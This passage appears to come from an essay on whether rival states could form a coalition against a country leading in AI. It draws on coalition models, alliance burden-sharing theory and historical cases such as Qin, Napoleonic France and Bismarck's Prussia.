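In these models, a state with more than half of all resources can conquer the others even if they all combine. A state with exactly half cannot, because the others together can match it. A threatened state can therefore sometimes save itself by raising the strongest state's share to exactly half.

Suppose A has 40, B has 35 and C has 25, and A and B are about to divide C. C can keep 15 instead of losing everything by handing 10 to A, which brings A to 50. A accepts because B would never have let it take more than that, since with 51 A could have gone on to conquer B. B now refuses to join any attack that would enlarge A. B is also afraid to attack C alone, because any damage B and C did to each other would leave A with more than half of what remained.

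Robert Powell and Emerson Niou each pointed out this possibility to Wagner, who accepted it provided that the transfer goes through before the other attacker can respond. If B has time to make a counter-offer, B and C will prefer to stand together against A. A leader that wants to collect such payments therefore has a reason to negotiate quickly and privately with one country at a time.

In the AI case, a government might make this payment by giving the leader exclusive access to its engineers, data or chip components. The bargain is much riskier when growth rates differ. A leader with exactly half of all resources will have more than half as soon as it grows faster than the others, and it cannot credibly commit to leaving them alone. Ordeshook and colleagues extended the theory to include resource growth, preventive war, the costs of war and geography, all of which affect whether a distribution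 that is safe today will stay safe.

Nuclear weapons also weaken the rule that a majority can conquer the rest. North Korea has well under 1 percent of the world's economic output, but no coalition could invade it without risking a nuclear attack.

### Why coalitions fail although all would gain

Even when a coalition would leave every member better off, each may hope that another will do the work. Suppose any one of several rivals could stop the leader alone, but doing so would use up half of what it would gain. If each acts with the probability that leaves the others indifferent between acting and waiting, the chance that nobody acts is 25 percent with two rivals and about 42 percent with five. Buck-passing can therefore make a larger group of rivals less likely to respond.

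States that join a coalition may still contribute too little. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) treated the security an alliance provides as a public good, which members enjoy whether or not they contribute. They concluded that alliances spend less than would be best for their members, and that larger members pay more than their proportional share. Data from NATO and the United Nations supported both conclusions.

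For example, suppose total defence spending is *G* and each member's benefit is 2*v*√*G*, where *v* measures its stake. A member acting alone spends until one more dollar brings it one dollar of benefit, at *G* = *v*². The larger member, with *v* = 6, spends 36. The smaller member, with *v* = 3, would then gain only 50 cents from an extra dollar, so it spends nothing. Their combined stake is 9, so the best total for the two together is 81. Both would be better off at that level if the smaller member paid between 9 and 18 of it, but neither has a reason to spend more without an agreement.

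If the United States leads in AI, the same reasoning suggests that China would pay for most of any opposition and that smaller states would contribute little. The reasoning applies best to measures that slow the leader, since every rival benefits from the delay, and less well to a shared AI system, because members can refuse access to countries that do not pay.

Many countries that might object to American primacy are American allies. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, examined this problem through President Trump's pressure on Denmark over Greenland. They argued that most NATO members may privately support a norm against coercion within the alliance, but that each has an incentive to leave confronting the United States to others. In one of their games, enforcement has a tipping point because members will join if they expect enough others to. A public commitment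 by a few governments could then bring in many more, and a few refusals could stop the effort.

Fear of one's partners can also prevent a coalition. In Caplow's example, states A, B and C have strengths of 4, 3 and 2. If B and C destroy A, C is left alone with B, which is stronger. If C thinks that far ahead, it will refuse to help B destroy A. It will also refuse to help A destroy B, so all three states survive. Caplow's predictions differ because he assumes that the parties consider only the immediate result of an alliance.

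A coalition can reduce this fear by limiting its aims. If B and C only want to restrain A, C can still partner with A if B becomes threatening. A government that distrusts Beijing as much as Washington would have little reason to help China build superintelligence first, but it might support limits on both countries.

The leader can make all these problems worse with side payments, which are rewards to a state for staying out of the coalition. It only has to win over enough opponents to leave the rest too weak to stop it, and it can start with those that would accept the smallest rewards. Qin, for example, split its rivals by diplomacy and bribery as well as war.

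In *Selective Incentives in an Apex Game*, the sociologist Pamela Oliver studied a game in which weak players can either compete for an alliance with the strong player or form their own alliance, which must include all of them. One defector is therefore enough to defeat the weak players. The others can try to keep a wavering partner by outbidding the strong player, but they then have to agree on who will pay, which is another burden-sharing problem.

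Promises of future rewards make poor side payments because of the commitment problem. A shipment of chips is more convincing than a promise to share superintelligence later, but the chips also strengthen the recipient. A leader may prefer to offer computing time in its own data centres because it can withdraw that access, but a cautious recipient will value the offer less for the same reason.

Coalition size also involves a trade-off. If a coalition has more members than it needs, each can leave the work to others. When every member is needed, none can safely do this, but any one of them can demand major concessions for staying.

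### A closing window

A coalition may have enough combined strength at first but lose that advantage while its members are still negotiating. The following example illustrates this and does not estimate any real country's strength.

Suppose the leader has a strength of 40 and three other states have 30, 20 and 10. Together the three have 60. If they lose a fifth of that to duplicated work, incompatible equipment and slow joint decisions, the coalition's usable strength is 48, 20 percent more than the leader's.

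If the leader doubles its strength every year while the others grow by half, the leader catches up when

40 × 2^*t* = 48 × 1.5^*t*

where *t* is the time in years. The solution is *t* = ln(1.2)/ln(2/1.5), or about 7.6 months. If the leader grows by 60 percent a year instead, it needs about 2.8 years. The result also depends heavily on how much the coalition loses in pooling:

| Strength lost in pooling | Time until a leader that doubles each year catches up | Time until a leader that grows by 60 percent a year catches up |
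|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 months | 6.3 years |
| One fifth | 7.6 months | 2.8 years |
| One quarter | 4.9 months | 1.8 years |
| One third | No time | No time |

If a coalition loses nothing to internal friction, the leader catches up with it when the leader holds half of all resources. Any friction brings that date forward, so the leader can become safe from the coalition well before it holds half.

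Membership matters just as much. If the smallest state stays out, the other two have a combined strength of 50, or 40 after losing a fifth. They only match the leader at the start and fall behind immediately. The leader could therefore stay ahead of the coalition by paying off a single state a quarter as strong as itself.

Suppose the rivals take 26 months to respond, as in the earlier comparison of *C* and *R*. They are too late in every row of the table if the leader doubles each year. If the leader grows by 60 percent a year, they finish about eight months early when they lose a fifth of their strength in pooling, but about four months late when they lose a quarter.

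The coalition can gain time by recruiting members or by slowing the leader. Another member with a strength of 10 would extend the 7.6 months to about 14, while cutting the leader's growth from 100 to 60 percent a year would extend the period to 2.8 years. In this example, reducing the leader's supply of chips or electricity would gain more time than adding one small ally. The rivals could also speed up their growth by copying the leader's methods, and if they grew as fast as the leader, their advantage would last indefinitely.

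A leader can overtake a coalition without consolidating its lead. With a strength of 49 against the coalition's 48, for example, it would have little reason to expect an easy victory. But as the coalition's prospects decline, potential members may become less willing to join, and some may side with the leader while it still has a reason to reward them.

### Whether strengths add up

The example assumes that three states with strengths of 30, 20 and 10 have a combined strength of 60, less some friction. Caplow made the same assumption without the friction. Adding strengths is a reasonable approximation for armies, since two countries with ten divisions each can field twenty, although they may disagree over who commands them.

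Armies that fight at the same time can be stronger than the sum of their separate strengths. During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed that the strength of forces using aimed fire grows with the square of their numbers. Under that rule, a leader with 40 units has a strength of 1,600. Three opponents with 30, 20 and 10 units have a combined strength of 3,600 if they fight together, enough to defeat the leader. If the leader meets them one at a time, their strengths add up to only 900 + 400 + 100 = 1,400, so it could defeat all three and have about 14 units left.

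Some AI inputs are easier for a coalition to pool than others. Money is the easiest, but it helps only if someone will sell the coalition the equipment it needs. Chips pool well for running existing AI systems, because each country can run its own copies. Pooling chips to train a new model is harder, because they have to exchange large amounts of data as they work. Engineers therefore prefer to put them in one place or connect the sites with very fast links. Chips from different manufacturers may also need different software. A coalition that leaves its chips in separate national projects gets several smaller models instead of one large one.

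Researchers can move between countries, but they need housing, security clearances and a reason to refuse a better offer from the leader. A larger team is also harder to coordinate. Unlike labour, knowledge adds nothing if a partner already has it, as when two laboratories have discovered the same training method. Sharing can help both a great deal if each knows something the other does not. But a government cannot take back a method or a copy of a model once a partner has it, so fear of one's partners is a particular problem for joint AI programmes.

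If military advantage depends mainly on the best single model, a coalition's strength may be closer to that of its strongest member than to the sum of its members' strengths. In the example, the coalition would have 30 against the leader's 40, however many smaller states joined. The members could avoid this by building one system together, but they would have to decide where to put it, who controls it, and what happens if the host country refuses to share it.

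Control over a supply chain gives small states a different kind of power. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the machines that print the finest circuits on the most advanced chips. A country with an essential supplier can obstruct the leader without matching its wealth or computing power, provided that the leader has no large stockpile and no other source. If several countries make the same component, they all have to withhold it, and any one of them can profit by continuing to sell. The state with a strength of 10 could therefore be the coalition's most important member or make no difference to it, depending on what it produces.

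## Statistics on when states ally against the strongest

A coalition can fail to form even when every member would gain from it. Over the last five centuries, the great powers often allied against a state whose armies came close to dominating Europe, but they seldom allied against the state with the strongest navy, even when it was far ahead.

These counts test the theory of the balance of power. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, distinguish two claims within it. The first is that when a state threatens to dominate the others, they usually act to check it. The second is that this resistance normally keeps power divided among several states, so domination by one state (hegemony) is rare. The first claim could be true and the second false, since states may resist a leader and lose.

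### Leading land powers and leading sea powers

The American political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson ran two studies to test whether states ally against the strongest. Their 2005 study covers Europe from 1495 to the end of the twentieth century. It compares the leading land power's share of the great powers' military strength, measured by army size, with the alliances that other great powers formed against it.

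A state's share of military strength is more informative than its rank. Among five great powers, a leading state with 22 percent of all soldiers is barely above the average of 20 percent, while one with 45 percent outnumbers any three of the others combined if those are equally strong. According to *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson, 2007), the great powers systematically balanced against land powers that approached hegemony in Europe, but not against weaker leading states.

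Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, then asked the same question about the leading sea power in the wider world, measuring strength by navies instead of armies. Coalitions formed against it much less often than against the leading land power. As naval power became more concentrated in one state, opposing coalitions became fewer and smaller, and great powers allied with the leader more often than against it.

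They argue that armies and navies pose different threats. A large army can seize territory, overthrow a government and impose a new political system. A navy can do little of this to another great power, and its owner usually has less reason to try. The leading sea powers, which Levy and Thompson identify as the Netherlands in the seventeenth century, Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth, and the United States today, built their fleets mainly to protect and expand trade. Other countries might resent the terms of that trade, but they feared invasion far more. Siding with the leading sea power could also bring protection against a dangerous neighbour, better access to markets, or a share of the spoils in a coming war.

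The statistics concern relations among great powers, so they are a poor guide to how a middle power should expect a dominant state to treat it. A sea power that leaves France or Russia alone can still subjugate weaker countries. Levy and Thompson quote the British writer Norman Angell, who asked in 1915 why the world feared German militarism but not British "marinism", and answered that only militarism encroached on social and political freedom. That answer seems to overlook India, which Britain had conquered with the help of its sea power.

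However, Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) found that states that invest disproportionately in sea power are more likely to start disputes. Ships let a government intervene in distant places where its interests are slight, and their mobility makes it harder for others to judge the local balance of power. This finding is compatible with the rarity of coalitions, because a fleet can involve its owner in many small disputes without threatening the survival of any great power.

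Governments also paid attention to the balance of power at sea. The historian Izidor Janzekovic shows that early modern observers measured the strength of rival navies and applied balance-of-power ideas to them. They worried about the leading navy, but their worry seldom led to a large alliance against it.

### Blagden's objections

In 2011, David Blagden, a scholar of international security, published a critique of the 2010 study, and Levy and Thompson replied. Each of his objections suggests a different reason why the leading sea power faced so few coalitions, and these reasons have different implications for AI.

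One objection is that geography may explain the result. Britain is an island, and an ocean separates the United States from the great powers of Europe and Asia, so other states may have found them less threatening whatever kind of forces they had. One reason to take this seriously is Frendem's argument in *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems* (2016) that a state facing a potential hegemon also has to consider its neighbours, because opposing the hegemon uses up forces it may need closer to home and gives those neighbours a chance to ally with the hegemon. European cases from 1683 to 1913 supported the theory. On this account, France might have left British naval dominance alone because it had Prussia or Austria to worry about.

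The Netherlands offers a partial test, because it led at sea and had neighbours on land. England and France attacked it together in 1672, which seems to support Blagden. But England was also a rival sea power, and Levy and Thompson expect sea powers to threaten each other more than they threaten land powers. Levy (2022), in *Research Summary*, complicates the case further by rejecting the view that the Anglo-Dutch wars were purely about trade and giving domestic politics a critical role. There were many alliances over the five centuries but only a few leading sea powers, so statistics cannot fully separate the effect of their fleets from the effect of their location.

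Blagden also objected that the study leaves out arms build-ups. Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898 to challenge Britain, without first forming an alliance for the purpose. A count of alliances misses this kind of arming, known as internal balancing. Levy and Thompson set out to explain only the lack of a coalition against the leading power, and alliances are the right thing to count for that question. But a leading state that wants to know whether it will meet resistance has to consider both arms build-ups and alliances.

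A build-up by rivals also changes the measure of power itself. Suppose the leader has 50 of the world's 100 major warships, and two rivals build 15 more each. The leader's share falls from 50 to about 38 percent, so it appears less dominant in the data. If the two rivals also form an alliance, as challengers often do, the data will link the coalition to a low concentration of power, even though the leader's earlier dominance provoked the coalition.

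Victory in war has the opposite effect. Britain's share of naval power rose partly because it destroyed or captured many French and Spanish ships between 1793 and 1815. The lack of a naval coalition in the following decades may mean that other states accepted British dominance, or that they saw no hope of defeating it. Levy and Thompson emphasise acceptance, since leading sea powers often supply benefits that other countries want. Hopelessness would produce the same numbers, but the distinction matters for a leader in AI. If its rivals had given up, it could behave badly without provoking them, but if they had accepted its position, bad behaviour could lead them to form a coalition.

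Blagden's remaining objection is that denying the sea to an enemy costs less than controlling it. Controlling the sea means using it freely and keeping others off it, which takes a large fleet. A weaker state can use mines, submarines, torpedo boats and shore-based guns to make its coast too dangerous to approach. It may therefore feel safe without matching the leader's fleet or finding allies. Similarly, a country that cannot build the best military AI may still be able to protect itself by keeping its missile launchers moving and its command system off public networks. If such defences work, few states will ally against the leader, but the leader will not have a decisive strategic advantage.

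### Evidence from outside modern Europe

Most ideas about the balance of power come from modern Europe. To see whether they apply more widely, Kaufman and colleagues assembled eight case studies by historians and political scientists, two of which deal with Rome. The cases span more than 2,000 years, and in several of them one state came to dominate all the others:

| System | Period | What happened |
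|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 900–600 BC | Assyria conquered most of the region, until Babylonians and Medes destroyed it |
| Greek cities and Persia | Fifth century BC | An alliance of Greek cities defeated a Persian invasion |
| Mediterranean | From about 200 BC | Rome defeated its main rivals one after another |
| India | 600–232 BC | The kingdom of Magadha grew into an empire covering most of the subcontinent |
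| China | To 221 BC | Qin conquered its last six rivals |
| The Americas | 1400–1800 | The Aztecs and Incas dominated their regions before Spain conquered both |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 | China was usually the strongest state, and most neighbours accepted its rank |

Kaufman and colleagues found no general tendency towards balance. Threatened states sometimes combined, but they also passed the burden to each other, misjudged which state was the main danger, or failed to copy the reforms that had made the leader strong. Around 200 BC, for example, several Greek states feared Macedon and the Seleucid kingdom so much that they asked Rome for help.

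Whether a leader could turn victories into lasting dominance also depended on how well it could govern what it had conquered and whether new powers could enter from outside. Assyria became much more powerful when it replaced many tribute-paying local kings with provinces under its own governors, because it could then draw soldiers and taxes from them directly. In Europe, outside powers repeatedly helped maintain the balance of power, most obviously when the United States intervened in the world wars. A state that led the whole world in AI would face no newcomer from outside, because every potential opponent is already in the system.

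The book also compares how many decades systems spent under different distributions of power, such as one dominant state, two leading states or several. Frendem calls multipolarity, in which several great powers coexist, the most common structure in history, and includes the Warring States of ancient China as an example. Those states coexisted for about two and a half centuries before Qin conquered them all, so a count of decades makes the period mostly evidence for balance, even though its ending is evidence that consolidation can succeed. The ending matters more to a government asking whether a lead can become permanent, though the long delay suggests how difficult consolidation was.

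Levy calls it a puzzle that balancing blocked hegemony in Europe for a millennium but failed in other continental systems, including ancient China. Levy and Thompson warned in 2007 that the arrangements behind their European and maritime results were probably distinctive. The statistics are therefore strong evidence about those two settings, but applying them to AI requires judging which of the two, if either, AI resembles.

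### The missing coalition after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States with no serious competitor. Ikenberry, in *America Unrivaled*, considered the country's combination of military, economic, technological and cultural advantages greater than that of any earlier great power. If extreme concentrations of power provoke coalitions, one should have formed against it.

Kenneth Waltz, the most influential balance-of-power theorist, wrote in 1993 that hegemony leads to balance and had done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". In 2000 he still called the existing distribution of power "unnatural". The political scientist Christopher Layne predicted in 1993 that new great powers would end American dominance between 2000 and 2010.

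Some governments did want power to be spread more evenly among states. The French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, said in 1999 that all French foreign policy aimed at a world with several centres of power. But France remained an American ally. Between 1999 and 2009, NATO admitted twelve formerly communist countries, and no great-power alliance formed against the United States.

Robert Pape and T. V. Paul thought resistance to the United States had taken a milder form, soft balancing, and both counted the diplomatic opposition to the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example. In *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, Paul (2005) identified seven "second-tier major powers" capable of joining a coalition against the United States: China, Russia, India and four American allies (France, Britain, Germany and Japan).

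Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander replied that this behaviour was "identical to traditional diplomatic friction", according to Kaufman and colleagues. Allies had quarrelled with Washington long before 1991. Opposition counts as balancing only if it responds to American power, and a government may oppose a war simply because it thinks the war is a mistake. France's later conduct fits this simpler explanation. France rejoined NATO's integrated military command in 2009, six years after opposing the invasion of Iraq, although the United States was still far stronger than any other state.

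The theory lost ground as a result. Nexon, in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, concluded that at best a "weak" version might be salvageable and urged scholars to study balancing as something to be explained instead of treating it as a law. Theorists have offered several explanations for the missing coalition, and they imply different things about AI:

- For Levy and Thompson, there was no puzzle. The United States was a global sea power, and coalitions against such powers had always been uncommon.
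- Brooks and Wohlforth, in *World Out of Balance*, emphasised the size of the American lead. Once a state is far enough ahead, the others cannot match it even if they combine, so the attempt looks futile.
- Monteiro (2014), in *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, argued that American dominance could last in a nuclear world, although it would involve frequent conflict. A state with secure nuclear weapons has less need of a coalition to survive.
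- Ikenberry attributed much of the calm to American restraint and to institutions that gave other states a voice.

If Monteiro is right, we can infer little from the calm after 1991 about how rivals would respond to a leader that could defeat their second-strike forces, because such a leader would remove the protection that made American dominance tolerable. Monteiro also thought Washington had to accommodate the economic growth of its main competitors, especially China, to preserve its military lead. American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are hard to reconcile with that advice.

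### China, Russia and a late response

China's conduct has made it harder to argue that states have not balanced against the United States since 1991. China has built the world's largest navy by number of ships and is rapidly enlarging its nuclear arsenal. Some scholars describe its earlier policy as economic prebalancing, in which a state first closes the economic and technological gap and postpones a military challenge until it is stronger. A study of alliances would not have counted that policy as balancing.

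China and Russia have also moved closer together through joint military exercises, arms sales and trade that has helped Russia withstand Western sanctions. McCallion (2024), in *Grand strategy*, argues that the pursuit of American primacy unites its adversaries. The US National Defense University's *Strategic Assessment 2025* predicts that pressure on global institutions will split much of the world into opposing blocs around the great powers. But the friendship treaty that China and Russia signed in 2001 requires them only to consult when one is threatened, and does not require either to fight for the other. China's aims in Taiwan and Russia's in Ukraine would also bring them into conflict with Washington even if the United States were weaker.

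This partnership partly supports Waltz, whose prediction had no deadline. But Japan, Britain, France and Germany have not joined it, so it does not restore the claim that great powers almost always combine against the strongest. China's rise has given several Asian countries another reason to work with the United States. Levy and Thompson would expect this if China's neighbours see it as the leading land power in their region. Paine (2025) draws a related distinction in *By Land or by Sea* between maritime states and continental powers such as China and Russia, which Paine argues want to divide the world into spheres of influence.

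The slow pace of these responses matters more for AI. A response that takes twenty years can confirm a theory about centuries of history, but it would come far too late to stop a leader that needs only two years to secure its lead. Suppose, for illustration, that a dominant power has an 80 percent chance of provoking a coalition within ten years, and that the risk is constant over time. The chance that a coalition forms is then about 28 percent within two years and only about 8 percent within six months. A sudden and obvious threat would probably speed up the response, but we cannot tell from historical frequencies by how much. Those frequencies are a better measure of whether rivals respond than of *R*, the time rivals need.

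### Whether AI power is more like an army or a navy

Levy and Thompson's distinction depends on what other governments could lose. So far, much of the American lead in AI resembles commercial and naval dominance. Foreign companies rent American models and buy American-designed chips, and their governments worry about prices, access and dependence. If the comparison holds, a larger lead would not necessarily produce a larger coalition against the United States, and could attract more partners, as sea power did.

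That outcome would depend on the leader keeping the technology available. In 1780, Russia, Denmark and Sweden formed a League of Armed Neutrality to protect their shipping from British searches and seizures during the American War of Independence. The league showed that a sea power could provoke joint resistance by interfering with other countries' trade, although its members did not try to overthrow British naval dominance. A leader that withheld chips or cut off access to its models for political reasons would risk a similar response from countries that had been content to buy from it.

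AI that could find missile submarines or disable a rival's command system would pose a threat much closer to that of a dominant army. Without sending soldiers across a border, the leader could take away a rival's ability to prevent an invasion or resist demands to change its government. The European statistics are more relevant to this kind of AI, and they suggest that opposition would be strongest as the leader approached hegemony, not when it first moved ahead. But a fast-moving leader might go from an initial lead to near-hegemony before a coalition could form.

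Blagden's point about geography also affects the comparison. If other states tolerated Britain and the United States because British and American forces were far away, distance would not reassure them about AI, since software can reach a distant network as easily as a neighbouring one. But if the reason was that navies could not occupy other states' territory, the leader might still reassure others by keeping its AI out of weapons that threaten their survival.

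Such a limit would be hard to prove for a general-purpose AI model, because the same system may be able to write commercial software and search for weaknesses in an air-defence network. Everyone could see that British battleships could not capture Berlin, so Britain did not have to promise not to use them for that. A promise to use an AI model only for commercial software would face the commitment problem, because rivals could not be sure that the leading state would keep it.

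Governments may therefore judge the same lead differently. Japan relies on American protection against China, so it has reason to see American AI, like the American navy, as part of that protection. China has to consider what that AI could do to its nuclear forces. If both act on these views, the United States could have many allies and few declared opponents while China hardens its missile forces and builds its own AI models. Neither of these Chinese responses would appear in a count of alliances.

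## Leaders who met coalitions before 1945

A count of alliances shows whether rivals combined, but not how they did it or what happened to the leader afterwards. Four well-documented leaders fared very differently. Qin conquered all its rivals in ancient China. Napoleonic France beat successive coalitions for two decades before one defeated it. Prussia, under its minister-president Otto von Bismarck, unified Germany without facing a coalition, but a generation later the German Empire it had created was facing one.

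| Leader | Source of the lead | How long rivals took to combine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin | Reforms from 356 BCE | Eight allied responses in 135 years, none lasting | Conquered all six rivals by 221 BCE |
| Napoleonic France | Mass conscription from 1793 | Months for a first coalition, 20 years for one with all four main opponents | Defeated in 1814 and again in 1815 |
| Bismarck's Prussia | Army reform and industrial growth from about 1860 | No coalition formed | Unified Germany by 1871 |
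| Wilhelmine Germany | Unification and further industrial growth | 23 years from unification to the Franco-Russian alliance, 36 until Britain had settled with both | Defeated in 1918 |

### Qin and its divided neighbours

In the early fourth century BCE, Qin was weaker than the other great powers in China and had recently lost valuable land near the Yellow River to its neighbour Wei. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* traces Qin's rise to reforms that began in 356 BCE. Qin removed its nobles from government and chose officials on merit. Its administration extended through counties and villages to individual households. It gave land to every registered man and taxed almost everything a family produced above subsistence. Every man owed military service. Soldiers could earn land and honours for victories, and faced torture or death for desertion.

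After these reforms, Qin went on the offensive. By Hui's count, it started 7 percent of the wars involving great powers in the three centuries before 356 BCE and 54 percent afterward. Other states allied against Qin only eight times in response to these 51 later wars. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances, and the other three beat Qin without stopping its rise.

Strategists of the time were familiar with the idea of uniting weaker states against a strong one, which they called *hezong*. But the six states that Qin eventually conquered kept attacking each other, and wars among them made up more than a quarter of the great-power wars after 356 BCE. Qin often invaded one of them while it was busy fighting another. For decades Qin did not look like the main danger, because the eastern state of Qi was stronger until about 288 BCE. Qin became unmistakably the greatest threat only after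 an alliance crushed Qi in 284 BCE, 72 years after Qin's reforms began. By then, most of the states that might have stopped it were badly weakened.

Qin also used fraud and bribery to keep its rivals apart. In 312 BCE, Chu and Qi were both stronger than Qin and were allied with each other. Qin's king offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to leave the alliance. Chu agreed, but Qin handed over only six *li*. The king of Chu attacked Qin in anger, without help from Qi, and lost more land. In 247 BCE, an alliance under a single commander, a general from Wei, drove Qin's armies back to the Yellow River. Qin bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

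By then Qin held about half the territory in the system, close to the one-half threshold in the coalition models, and Hui judges that the six other states could no longer match it even together. Yet the allies won in 247 BCE, so a good commander with authority over all their forces could make up for some of the difference in strength.

Until this point, Qin had mostly taken land in pieces too small to unite its neighbours against it. In 236 BCE it switched to rapid conquest. The strategist Li Si had warned King Zheng that the other states might recover and ally again if Qin continued slowly. Qin used bribes as well as armies, and took the first of the six states in 230 BCE and the last nine years later. Consolidation took 135 years from the first reforms, with the final campaign taking only the last 15.

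According to the historian Sima Qian, the Chu minister Qu Yuan warned his king that Qin was a country of tigers and wolves and could not be trusted. The king went to meet Qin's ruler anyway, and Qin held him captive until he died. Sima Qian served the Han dynasty, which had replaced Qin and had an interest in discrediting it. Even allowing for that, Qin had a reputation for treachery long before its final conquests, but this did not produce a lasting coalition.

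### Napoleon's divided enemies

France's military lead also came from mobilising its population. In August 1793 the revolutionary government made all unmarried men aged 18 to 25 liable for immediate service. It promoted officers on merit, among them Napoleon Bonaparte, who seized power in 1799.

Other states combined quickly against France. Austria and Prussia were at war with it in 1792, and Britain, Spain and the Dutch had joined them by the spring of 1793. Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, credits Britain with leading five coalitions against France between 1793 and 1815. Britain could borrow more cheaply than its rivals and used the money to pay for its allies' armies. It also had little interest in taking territory on the continent, so its partners had less to fear from it than from France.

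Keeping the allies together was much harder. Prussia made peace with France in 1795, partly so it could focus on the division of Poland. Spain made peace the same year and was fighting for the French side by the end of 1796. Austria fought on until 1797, when it accepted Venice as part of the settlement.

The allies who did fight often fought separately. In 1805 Napoleon surrounded an Austrian army at Ulm before the Russians could reach it, then beat the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz. Prussia had been about to join them but accepted Hanover from Napoleon instead. The next year Prussia went to war while its Russian allies were still far away, and suffered two crushing defeats in one day. In 1809 Austria tried again, but the British army sent to help landed in the Netherlands more than three weeks after Napoleon had won the decisive battle. For most of his career, Napoleon thus had the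 advantage that Lanchester's rule predicts for a leader whose opponents fight one at a time.

Scholars disagree about whether this counts as balancing. Rosecrance and Lo (1996), in *Balancing, Stability, and War*, argue that states did not balance against Napoleon until 1813, even though he threatened the international system as much as the Soviet Union did after 1945. Whiteneck replies that many states sided with France only after threats or military defeat, and that the period from 1792 should be treated as one struggle.

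Whiteneck is more convincing about Austria, which fought France in four separate coalitions before 1813. But Prussia took Hanover without having lost a battle, and Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia did not all fight France at the same time until August 1813. For a leading state, whether its rivals fight together matters more than what their behavior is called. The first coalition against France formed within months, but one that could win took twenty years to form.

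### How the blockade and the invasion of Russia united them

In 1805 the British navy destroyed much of the French and Spanish fleets at Trafalgar, which ended any realistic prospect of invading Britain. Napoleon tried to ruin Britain's trade instead. From November 1806 he banned British goods from every port he controlled, a policy known as the Continental System.

The ban could work only if all of Europe took part, so every gap gave Napoleon a reason to intervene again. When Portugal refused to close its ports, French troops invaded. Napoleon then deposed the Spanish royal family in 1808 and put his brother on the throne, which started a guerrilla war that a British army helped to sustain. He had made another brother king of Holland, but annexed the country in 1810 after that brother tolerated smuggling. Soon afterwards he annexed the German North Sea coast, including the duchy of Oldenburg,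 whose ruler was related by marriage to Tsar Alexander of Russia.

Russia joined Napoleon's blockade of Britain in 1807 after losing a war to France. The blockade hurt Russian landowners, who had sold timber, hemp and grain to Britain, and the rouble lost much of its value. At the end of 1810, Tsar Alexander I opened his ports to neutral ships, many of which carried British goods, and put heavy duties on French luxuries. Napoleon invaded in June 1812 with about 600,000 soldiers, half of them from allied or subject states. He lost most of this army.

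The disaster changed what other governments thought they could achieve. In December a Prussian general signed a truce with the Russians without asking his king, and Prussia changed sides early in 1813. Austria offered Napoleon terms that would have left him a large empire, and declared war in August when he refused them. Both had sent troops to help him invade Russia fourteen months earlier.

This coalition had also learned from the earlier ones. Its commanders agreed to retreat whenever they met Napoleon, to attack his marshals when he was absent, and to combine their armies for the main battle. They combined them at Leipzig in October 1813, where more than 300,000 allied soldiers defeated fewer than 200,000 of Napoleon's. In March 1814 the four powers promised in the Treaty of Chaumont not to make peace separately. Each agreed to keep 150,000 men in the field, and Britain added £5 million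 in subsidies. These terms addressed the failings that had broken up the earlier coalitions. The allies entered Paris at the end of the month.

Hui compares Napoleon with Qin and attributes Napoleon's failure to his dependence on others. King Zheng raised 600,000 soldiers against Chu from Qin's own population. Napoleon needed allies to supply half of a similar force, although France may have had more people than all the Warring States combined. Qin slaughtered defeated armies so that its rivals could not recover. Napoleon wanted the states he defeated as allies, so he had to leave them with armies, which they rebuilt quickly once they turned against him. British money gave those allies another reason to abandon him.

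Britain's position may explain as much as France's weakness does. *Theories of General War* (Levy, 1985) cites the historian Ludwig Dehio, who identified six attempts to dominate Europe, from the Habsburg emperor Charles V to Hitler, and thought each had failed only because a power at the edge of the continent intervened. Qin's neighbours had no equivalent of Britain, a rich island state that could pay for their armies after a defeat.

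Hostility to Napoleon was widespread long before 1813. In 1804 his soldiers kidnapped a French prince, the Duke of Enghien, from neutral territory and shot him after a hurried trial. The Russian court went into mourning, but Tsar Alexander became Napoleon's ally three years later. Years of occupation and forced contributions then made it easier to recruit soldiers against Napoleon, but governments acted on their resentment mainly when they thought they could win. His bad reputation lasted after he lost power. When American troops invaded Florida in 1818, a London newspaper compared the invasion to "the repulsive practice of Napoleon, who first invaded, and then condescended to explain".

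### Bismarck's Prussia

Bismarck explained himself before he invaded. Prussia's lead began with a reform that introduced universal conscription and lengthened service from two years to three (Gresham College, *War and Peace in Europe from Napoleon to the Kaiser*). Parliament refused to approve the budget, and King Wilhelm I appointed Bismarck in 1862 to overcome its resistance. Prussia's railways and steel industry were also growing fast, but Austria, France and Russia were each strong enough to obstruct Prussia.

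In 1848 Prussian troops entered Schleswig and Holstein in the name of German national unity. The two duchies were under the Danish king and had large German populations. Britain and Russia threatened to intervene, Austria later did the same, and Prussia gave way. When Prussia invaded the duchies again in 1864, Austria helped, and Britain and Russia did not intervene.

Goddard (2008), in *When Right Makes Might*, argues that no coalition formed against Prussia because of how it justified its expansion. These justifications worked through three mechanisms, one of which was signaling constraint. In November 1863 Denmark adopted a constitution that conflicted with the Treaty of London of 1852, in which the great powers had settled the status of the duchies. Bismarck claimed to be enforcing that treaty. Austrian ministers did not trust him, but they thought a joint operation would hold Prussia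 to its word, and they committed 23,000 soldiers.

Prussia also set what Goddard calls rhetorical traps, which leave opponents no grounds for resisting. British prime minister Lord Palmerston had warned in July 1863 that Denmark would not fight alone if attacked. His case for intervention rested on the treaty, so it failed when Prussia claimed to be defending the same treaty. French emperor Napoleon III had called for borders that followed nationality. Bismarck used nationalist language with him, and the emperor concluded that he could not return Germans to Danish rule while demanding that Austria give Venetia to Italy.

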